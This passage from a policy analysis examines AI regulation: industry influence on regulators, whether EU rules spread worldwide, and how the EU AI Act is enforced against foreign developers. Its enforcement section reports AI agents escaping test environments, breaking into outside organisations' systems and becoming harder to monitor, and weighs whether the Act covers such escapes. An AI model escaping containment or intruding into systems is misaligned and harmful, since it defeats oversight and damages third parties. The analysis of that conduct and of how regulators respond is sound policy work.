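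It is also unclear who persuaded whom. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, a month before OpenAI's submission, so OpenAI may have been telling the government what it wanted to hear. However, Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported at the start of 2024 that companies regularly used the China argument with policymakers. Officials also have their own reasons to worry about China, and rivalry with China can also be a reason for caution, as it is for Amodei.

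### Governments that need the companies

A regulator may treat a company leniently if it needs the company's cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements were voluntary, so the institute might lose access to a company's next model if its findings embarrassed that company. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* presents the agreements as a sign that the government had agreed to defer to the industry's expertise. It adds that much of the industry then fought California's attempt to make some safety duties compulsory.

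The agreements alone don't establish this, because they also gave the government information it had no general legal power to demand. Secrecy makes it hard to judge how independent such testers are. Yew and Judge note that Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

A regulator depends less on AI companies when it has a legal right to examine their models, as the EU's AI Office does. The US government also had some leverage when Anthropic promised it staff and computing power in June 2026, because it had the company's models under export controls at the time. Still, an agency that gets used to a developer's staff and computers will find it harder to work without them.

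National partnerships create a wider dependence. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, and the United Arab Emirates became the first partner that month. The programme offers governments versions of ChatGPT for their citizens, support for local start-ups and help building data centres, while partner countries help pay for the infrastructure. A government that joins can become OpenAI's regulator, customer and business partner at once. Even if OpenAI makes no threats, officials can see that fining it might endanger a data centre that ministers have promised to voters, or a service that schools use every day.

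Birhane and colleagues' list would probably miss such a case, because they counted economic pressure on governments only if a company made an explicit threat. For this reason, they removed one label from a report that the French developer Mistral had partnered with a German defence company. Neither they nor Wei and colleagues tested whether partner governments regulate developers more gently, so these partnerships are a reason to watch for capture but not yet evidence of it. Companies also depend on governments, because a host government has some leverage over a data centre on its soil.

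### When influence may serve the public

Wei and colleagues consider industry participation inevitable, and often desirable because it can bring in technical knowledge like that shown by OpenAI and Anthropic in their debate over perplexity. They recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, and stronger transparency rules. These measures would make it easier for officials to check what companies say.

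Companies also disagree too much for a regulator to please them all. Anthropic and Meta, for example, disagree over whether an agency should be able to block a release. Officials can use one company's arguments to test another's. This gives some protection against an industry that wants no rules, but less against what Gomez fears, a rule that suits a few companies at the expense of the rest. Rivals can also unite when it suits them. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and another interviewee thought an apparent industry consensus influenced governments most.

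Some developers ask for rules that would cost them money, such as the compulsory waiting period in Amodei's November outline. This suggests that companies don't always want less regulation. They also care about how their costs compare with their rivals'. Compliance costs of $20 million a year are 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to catch up. Legislators can limit this effect with thresholds, as California did when it reserved its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. Public requests also need checking against private conduct, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

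A rule that favours large companies may still be right. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's view. Drug companies in the United States must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large firms can more easily afford, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Both sets of rules may have made people safer anyway. Similarly, a compulsory test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could be worth having even if only five companies could pay for it. The advantage to those five is a drawback that legislators should weigh, but it does not prove that the companies captured the legislators.

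Fear of capture can also lead people to want less regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape any law written specially for AI, and prefers general law, such as the rules on fraud and liability for harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument against a central government regulator. It notes that capture need not involve corruption, and that professions such as law and medicine, whose incomes AI may threaten, could also try to use the regulator for their own ends.

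General law is harder for one industry to rewrite, but it mostly compensates people after they are harmed, so it is little use against a catastrophe. Dickinson's preferred outcome is also close to what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. If companies persuaded a legislature not to pass a law that the public needed, that would be capture too. It would be especially hard to detect, because there are no drafts to compare when nobody has proposed a law.

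## Do companies change their products worldwide or only where the law applies?

Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply EU duties on training, testing and internal procedures everywhere, because doing that work twice is expensive, and to offer some cheaper product features only in Europe. Most of the evidence available by late 2026 to test this concerns privacy law. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

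### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, though few of these companies build frontier models. The researchers gave more places in the sample to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, then mostly chose the companies with the highest market value and the most employees. They used a language model to extract only explicit statements from each company's public reports, policies and web pages. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries.

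Only 13% of the companies said they followed a named framework for governing AI, and 53% of those named the EU AI Act. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports a further analysis by the Foundation, in which 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation described this as a Brussels Effect that was "not yet broad-based" but already visible.

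That 47% represents few companies. Thirteen per cent of 2,972 is about 386 companies, 53% of those is about 205, and 47% of those is about 96. At least 2,296 companies in the sample were based outside the EU, so at most about 4% of non-EU companies cited the Act, although one in five American IT companies did. At least 16% of EU companies cited it.

Hajdari's article also says that these non-EU companies had no legal obligation to follow the Act. But a company based outside the EU can still be bound by it. The Act covers a company in Tokyo, for example, if it sells an AI system in the EU or if people in the EU use the system's output. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* therefore treats this legal reach beyond the EU as separate from other kinds of Brussels Effect. If the Tokyo company follows the Act for its European customers, it is complying with the law, and it would be an example of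 de facto spillover only if it did the same for customers in Japan.

Citing a law is also much weaker evidence than changing a product. A company might mention the Act because investors expect it to, because its lawyers have started preparing, or because its engineers have changed a product. The Foundation's figures suggest that far more companies make general statements about AI than adopt specific practices: 43.7% of companies reported an AI strategy, but only 12.4% reported a policy of having people oversee their AI systems, and 2.7% a formal register of their models. Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as strategy and board oversight, but this may be because they are larger. The biggest companies in the sample were nearly twice as likely as the smallest to have an AI strategy.

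For *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the Act up to September 2026. They found just over 1,500 among more than 4 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Statements about compliance mostly assigned responsibility for it, sometimes to the next user, and rarely explained how anyone had achieved it. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose.

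The search is poor evidence about OpenAI or Google, because developers can change a model without naming the law that prompted the change, and most people who upload to Hugging Face are not frontier developers. But it suggests that the Act had not yet become a routine concern for the wider community that builds and adapts models.

### What OpenAI changed to return to Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

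The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for lifting its order against OpenAI. One condition was an age check for everyone connecting from Italy. Another was that OpenAI give users, "at least" those in Italy, an easy way to object to its training on their conversations. OpenAI was free to extend these changes beyond Italy, so the case is a useful test of whether a company will change its product in places where the law doesn't require it.

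OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, and its changes reached different groups of people:

- **Italy only:** users had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were over 13 and had a parent's consent, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023).
- **Europe:** anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, could fill in an online form to keep their personal data out of training. The Garante's list of changes, reproduced in Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*, limits this right to individuals in Europe.
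- **Everywhere:** OpenAI published a notice explaining what personal data it used to train its models. It also let users turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training.

Lewis Silkin described the control over training as a measure for European users, but OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced it for all users, three days before the service returned to Italy. This is the best candidate for de facto spillover in the case, because users in Brazil got a privacy control resembling one the Garante had demanded, and OpenAI could have withheld it from them, as it did the objection form.

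But OpenAI may have had its own reasons for adding the control. It described the control as easier than its existing opt-out process, and in the same announcement it promised a subscription for professionals who wanted more control over their data. Italy probably affected the timing, but OpenAI might have added the control anyway.

None of these changes required OpenAI to train a new model. When people complained that ChatGPT had produced false information about them, the company offered to delete the data because it could not reliably correct it.

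### European launches that came late or not at all

A company can also respond to a strict rule by keeping a product out of that market, which changes nothing for users elsewhere. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets to regulation.

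Data protection law was the main cause, especially the rules on training with personal data. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributed the higher EU figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This result is preliminary because the Act's rules for these models had applied for only ten months of the eight-year period, and regulators could not yet fine anyone under them.

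Several well-known products show how differently companies handled the problem, and what reasons they gave:

- **Google's Bard.** Google opened this chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July. The Irish data protection regulator had said in June that Google had not given it enough information. Google said it was consulting experts and regulators first.
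- **Meta AI.** In June 2024 Meta put off the European launch of its assistant after the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta said that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. It launched a text-only version in March 2025, using a model that it had not trained on EU users' data.
- **Llama 3.2.** In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming models that handle images from the EU, because regulation there was too unpredictable. When it released them in September, the licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.
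- **Apple Intelligence.** In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back these AI features because the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might force it to open its devices to rivals in ways that weakened security. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay. Bill Echikson of the Digital Innovation Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought uncertainty about fines explained the late launches, but that companies might also be "making a political point about overregulation". GovAI attributed nine of its 68 cases mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

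In 2024, Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, but European developers could build the same model into their own products from the first day. The model's weights therefore did not cause the app's delay.

Delays have become less common. GovAI found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. Shortly before the Fable 5 order, it suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

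### Training, process and features compared

| Case | What the rule concerned | Where the company made the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's age check, 2023 | Product feature | Italy |
| ChatGPT's control over chat history and training, 2023 | Product feature | Worldwide |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | Product feature | None elsewhere; late on European iPhones |
| ChatGPT's objection form, 2023 | Company process | Europe |
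| ChatGPT's notice about training data, 2023 | Company process | Worldwide |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Company process | None elsewhere; late in the EU |
| Meta AI, 2024–25 | Training data | Left EU users' data out; late in the EU |
| Llama 3.2 image models, 2024 | Training data | None elsewhere; withheld from the EU |

Companies could cheaply limit most of these features to one region and, as the theory predicts, usually did. The exception is the ChatGPT setting that lets users control whether their chats are used for training. It resembles the cookie notices that many websites worldwide show all their visitors, which Brookings gave as an example of de facto spillover from EU privacy law.

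The training cases fit the theory less well. Meta avoided training a second model for Europe, as Siegmann and Anderljung would have expected, but it obeyed the privacy rule by leaving Europeans' data out of its single model, and it could still use Americans' public posts. A rule about whose data a company may use can therefore affect the model everyone gets without protecting anyone outside Europe. A rule about how the model must behave should spread more easily, because the company can't satisfy it by removing one group's data.

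The AI Act contains some duties closer to that kind, but they are too new to support a firm conclusion. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would mostly follow the Act in the United States too, including its requirement to respect copyright holders who opt out of training. It identified compulsory evaluations as the most likely reason for a company to make separate products, because they would delay launches. GovAI's data up to May 2026 contain no clear case of this.

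Compliance inside the EU has also been incomplete. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* reported in 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, that some companies had published only a paragraph or two. Users outside the EU can read these summaries too, but they would learn very little from them.

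The evidence on whether companies change their processes worldwide is mixed. The most likely examples of a regional rule having worldwide effect are the global safety policies that some developers have written to fit the EU's Code of Practice. Privacy regulators, by contrast, often negotiate for their own residents. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, made or promised changes to their UK data protection policies after pressure from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. The changes include clearer information and easier ways for people to use their rights. The companies' promises were about the UK, and the ICO has no authority to check whether a user in Kenya benefits.

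All of this evidence is biased towards local changes, because the press reports late launches but not decisions to build one compliant version for all markets. GovAI's method would record such a version as a normal release, so the 89% of releases that reached the EU on time could include models that companies had adapted to European law worldwide, as well as models that needed no adapting.

### How five countries' laws compare with the EU Act

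De jure spillover is easier to observe, since anyone can compare the texts of two laws. Another country might copy four features of the EU Act: its bans on some uses of AI, its extra duties for high-risk uses, its required checks before some systems go on sale, and its large fines.

| Country | What resembles the EU Act | What differs | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI; notices for generative AI; a computing threshold for the largest models | No bans; no compulsory outside audit; fines of at most ₩30 million | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |
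| Japan | General aims such as transparency | No risk classes, bans or fines; companies should cooperate with government policy | In force since 2025 |
| Brazil | Classes of excessive, high and lower risk, with the first of these banned | Senators weakened some high-risk duties after industry objected | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; still before the lower house at the end of 2025 |
| Canada | Duties to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems | The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations | The bill died in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended |
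| Vietnam | Risk classes; prohibited practices; assessment of high-risk systems before use | Fewer risk classes; more support for domestic industry | Passed in December 2025; in force since March 2026, with extra time for existing systems |

South Korea's law borrows from the EU's, but its largest fine is worth about €21,000, while the EU can fine a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. A frontier developer would hardly notice the Korean fine, though it might still comply to keep good relations with the government and its Korean customers.

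### The argument that few countries copied the Act

Anda Bologa disputes the claim of de jure spillover in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. Many countries imitated the EU's privacy law, but Bologa found only three following the AI Act. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and Peru's laws echo the Act but may lack effective oversight. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches.

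Bologa gives several reasons. The Act combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, so even European lawyers struggle to interpret it. It came before governments had agreed on an approach in international bodies. It also makes companies pay for assessments and paperwork before they sell anything, while Britain and Japan let them release a product and watch for problems. Finally, most governments agree that privacy needs protection, but many expect AI to bring more benefits than risks.

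Bologa could have made the argument more strongly, because the essay still counted Canada's bill, which had already died. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules, which makes them a less attractive model. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?* (2025) likewise concluded that the effect was less apparent for AI than for e-commerce and social media.

Vietnam is the best evidence that other countries do follow the EU's approach. It passed a binding law that sorts AI by risk and requires high-risk systems to be assessed before use, which is the part of the EU's approach that South Korea left out. Privacy Laws & Business also gives Chile as an example of a country emulating the Act. Norway is weaker evidence because it is preparing a national version as a member of the EU's single market through the European Economic Area, and countries outside that arrangement face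 no such pressure.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* (Musthafa and Arundhati, 2025) claims more broadly that the Act has influenced third countries and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which put elements of it into cooperative policy documents. These documents show that officials have read the Act, but they don't bind companies, so they are weaker evidence than Vietnam's law.

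The disagreement is partly about what counts as copying. Bologa is right that there has been very little if copying means adopting most of the Act, including its bans and heavy fines, but South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam all qualify if adapting some of its ideas is enough. So far, other countries have taken up the Act's categories more than its penalties, which fits Crum's account of governments borrowing selectively from one another better than the idea of a single European standard.

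It may also be too early to compare the AI Act with EU privacy law. The EU adopted its first general privacy directive in 1995, more than twenty years before the current regulation took effect, so other countries had a long time to study and imitate it. The AI Act has been in force for just over two years. Bologa accepts that a serious AI accident could make governments look for a ready-made law.

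### How to tell spillover from coincidence

Some of what looks like European influence would have happened anyway, because companies test models to give customers reliable products, and governments have their own reasons to worry about AI.

The most useful comparison is between companies that sell in the EU and similar companies that don't. If both groups adopt a practice at the same rate, EU law is probably not the cause. The Foundation could run this test by recording where companies sell as well as where they have their headquarters. The practice should also take money or effort to adopt, and no local law should require it. This last condition has become harder to meet in the United States, where a developer that published a safety framework in 2026 could have been following Californian law, the EU's Code or its own earlier policy.

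A general resemblance between a country's law and the EU AI Act is weak evidence of copying, because sorting AI by risk is an obvious idea. Stronger evidence would be a law that repeats the Act's list of high-risk uses in nearly the same words, or keeps a provision that makes sense only inside the EU. Drafting records can also help if they show officials working from the European text or companies asking for it.

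By postponing its high-risk rules until December 2027, the EU has also created a natural test of whether they affect companies elsewhere. Suppose a bank in Singapore had started checking the credit-scoring system it uses for local customers in the way the Act requires. If it stops now, it was probably responding to the EU's deadline. If it continues, it may have its own reasons, or it may have already paid to set up the checks and see no point in dropping them. If a company with no European customers and no similar law at home starts such checks during the delay, that would be hard to count as spillover from the Act.

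## Can a regulator enforce its rules against a foreign AI company?

A company that can safely ignore a European rule in Europe has little reason to follow it in Brazil. The EU is the best test of whether a host state can enforce its AI rules because it has a large market, detailed duties for frontier developers and, since 2 August 2026, a regulator that can punish developers who breach those duties.

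### How the AI Act reaches a company outside the EU

The AI Act applies to a foreign developer once it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. This means supplying the model there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if users pay nothing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads, cloud services, apps and APIs (which let other companies' software use a model) as ways to do this. A developer in San Francisco therefore can't avoid the Act by keeping its servers in the United States. The AI Office bases its enforcement on the Commission's reading, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

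Before entering the EU market, a company based elsewhere must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Under *Article 54*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the company has written its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. A representative that has reason to think the company is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator someone in the EU to question, but the Act fines the developer, and appointing a representative doesn't bring any of the developer's money into the EU.

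The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a hundred times the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. It must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

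### From a request for information to a fine

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check whether a developer complies | Documents, test results and answers to questions |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code, for its own staff or outside experts |
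| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, steps to reduce a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose the AI Office asks a developer how it tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, and gets a vague answer. The European Commission's official text of *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model itself on that ground, after consulting a board of the member states. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. A developer that disobeys faces a fine.

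The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access and again before it orders anything. If the developer offers commitments in the second dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. Many AI cases may also end in negotiated commitments.

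The Commission can fine a developer for refusing the first request, without going through the remaining steps. Christoph gives the maximum fine for such a refusal as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. But Article 101, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), sets it at 3% or €15 million, the same as for other breaches.

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) shows that the Commission can directly order a developer to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and the representative. It cannot do the same for the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. To order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation first, which could matter in practice because evaluations take the kind of expertise that the AI Office has least of. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or restrict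 the model, since Article 93 does not make restriction depend on an evaluation.

The maximum AI fine is lower than the maximum under the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms (6% of turnover) or its privacy law (4%). But the Commission imposes AI fines itself, while national authorities handle privacy cases, and some of them have been slow and short of staff.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents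 AI developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then, and he took the requests to mean that it now expected developers to have finished preparing.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

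In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic said that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies told the European Commission before the public. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and in October used its formal powers to request more information, including whether the agents had affected any organisation in the EU.

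In November the Commission questioned the companies again. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, the AI Office had made two foreign developers answer questions they had not fully answered voluntarily, but it had not publicly ordered either of them to change anything.

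This is not slow by the Commission's standards. The Digital Services Act began to bind the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, the American social network, within months, but it fined nobody in the first year. It first fined X in December 2025, for €120 million. Christoph argues that the early proceedings affected companies anyway, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality saw that the Commission would use it. The same law already covers some AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission began investigating X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok.

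### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the agents got out, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing at all.

The Act's text gives the narrow reading considerable support. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page likewise states that these activities are not subject to the regulation. On this reading, if an agent escapes from a pre-release test, computer crime or liability law applies rather than the Act, however much damage the agent does.

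The broader reading relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines apply these duties from the start of a model's main training run, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The AI Office can therefore ask a developer that sells a model in Europe how it managed that model's risks before release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case see a possible argument of this kind, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

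Whether the duties applied depends largely on which models escaped. If a model was already on sale in the EU, the company was not testing it "before" release, so the exclusion doesn't apply. If it was an early version of a model that later went on sale, the Commission can argue that the duties already applied to it. If it was an experimental model that the company never sold in Europe, the narrow reading looks right.

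Article 2(8) also provides that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. Although the agent attacked a working company's servers, its accidental escape fits this definition poorly.

Companies also use unreleased models for their own work, such as writing code or designing the next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out how the Act might cover this. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent has arguably put that system into service in the EU. In that case, recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats the model inside the system as placed on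 the market. The Act might apply even to an agent that runs only in California, if the Dublin staff use its output.

A company's best reply is in the same recital, which exempts a developer's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The company could say that an internal research assistant fits this description. The AI Office could answer that a model which writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is essential to that chatbot. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, but it is unclear whether a company's work on its next product counts as scientific.

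Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal use unless the research exemption applies, but that research and testing before a company starts using a model internally are probably outside the Act. So even this broad reading gives the Commission limited help with escapes that happened during tests, though it would help more if the companies were already using those models for ordinary work.

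The gap can last for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The law in California, the companies' home state, is clearer on this point than the EU's because SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

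Only the Court of Justice can settle the dispute, and it will probably do so only if the Commission takes a decision and a company challenges it. Even if the Commission won, the EU's power to act would not match the danger. An AI agent in an American data centre can attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not its developer has European customers, but the AI Act covers developers mainly because they do business in Europe.

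### Staff, expertise and access to Mythos

In May, Christoph described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cited a report by Pour Demain, a European think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission was adding staff when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and it appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It will need the extra help, because checking answers from 30 companies is much harder than sending them questions.

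Pour Demain and two other groups made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises. The Act's most demanding duties depend largely on what developers report about themselves, so the groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

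In spring 2026 European officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model because of its skill at cyberattacks, but without legal powers they had obtained only talks with the company at that stage. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own in May. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier reported only "good exchanges" with Anthropic and would not speculate about access, according to KFGO. Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

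Regnier said that once the AI Office had its powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Those powers include demanding access to models, but whether they cover Mythos depends on the dispute about unreleased models. Anthropic could argue that a model it shares with a few American partners is not on the EU market. That argument becomes much harder to make once a single European bank uses the model, even for free.

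The US government could also prevent an inspection. Its June export order would have kept the AI Office's evaluators from accessing Mythos 5. If such an order were in force when the Commission demanded access, Anthropic would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties, and it would almost certainly obey the US order.

When OpenAI offered access, the European Commission had not yet decided who should receive it. The Decoder reported that Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as candidates.

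### Trade pressure

The US government has treated European fines on American technology companies as a trade dispute. In September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the EU fined Google €2.95 billion. That December, days after the EU fined X, the US trade representative named European companies that could face retaliatory fees or restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. Pixel Magazine's *UE prepara processos contra OpenAI e Anthropic por fugas de agentes* (2026) notes that fines over the escaped agents could reopen this conflict.

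The threat works because the cost of tariffs would fall on businesses outside the dispute. If the Commission fined OpenAI and the United States responded with tariffs, German carmakers or Irish drug companies could lose money, and their governments would then complain to Brussels. The AI Office would find those complaints hard to ignore because it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. The same commissioners would weigh the fine against the tariff. The Italian authority that suspended ChatGPT in 2023, by contrast, was independent of its government and had no responsibility for trade policy.

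American pressure has not stopped the EU from fining large technology companies. In the last week of July 2026 alone, it imposed billions of euros in fines, according to Fortune (2026). But those cases rested on older laws and, often, years of investigation. Pressure is more likely to affect whether the Commission opens a doubtful case, how long the case takes and how large the fine is, and outsiders can rarely tell what the Commission would have done without it. Some of the pressure may ease. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and according to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would be more open to global AI rules.

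### Paying, leaving or ignoring the order

A company could also respond to enforcement by leaving. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy within a month of blocking it there.

Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, it weighs more heavily on companies that earn little of their revenue in the EU. Suppose two developers each have a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, so that each risks a fine of up to €300 million. One earns €2 billion a year in the EU, and the maximum fine would cost it less than two months of that revenue. The other earns €100 million a year there, so the same fine would cost it three years of EU revenue. The first will probably stay and negotiate, while the second has a strong reason to leave or never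 to enter. Europeans would also notice the second company's departure less.

A company that leaves the EU still owes any fine for an earlier breach, but the Commission has to collect it. That is fairly easy if the company has offices, bank accounts and customers in the EU, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It is harder if the company's assets are in the United States, where courts traditionally refuse to enforce another government's penalties. For example, between 2022 and 2024 data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed more than €90 million in fines and penalties on Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU. Clearview denied that EU law applied to it, and the Dutch authority complained in 2024 that the earlier fines had not changed its conduct.

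Restricting or recalling a model avoids the problem of collecting a fine, but it takes the product away from European businesses and leaves the developer free to sell it elsewhere. The Commission would find such a step hard to justify for a leading model unless the danger was serious.

With open-weight models, even a recall may achieve little. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that developers of such models declare their own compliance, that regulators can't verify it, and that developers based abroad face no meaningful consequences for ignoring EU rules. The argument is too strong for a company like Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe and could lose that business. It is more accurate for a small foreign laboratory that publishes its weights and earns nothing in the EU. The Commission could order that laboratory to withdraw its model, and European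 platforms might remove their copies, but copies already downloaded would stay in use.

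## What happens when company safety policies become law

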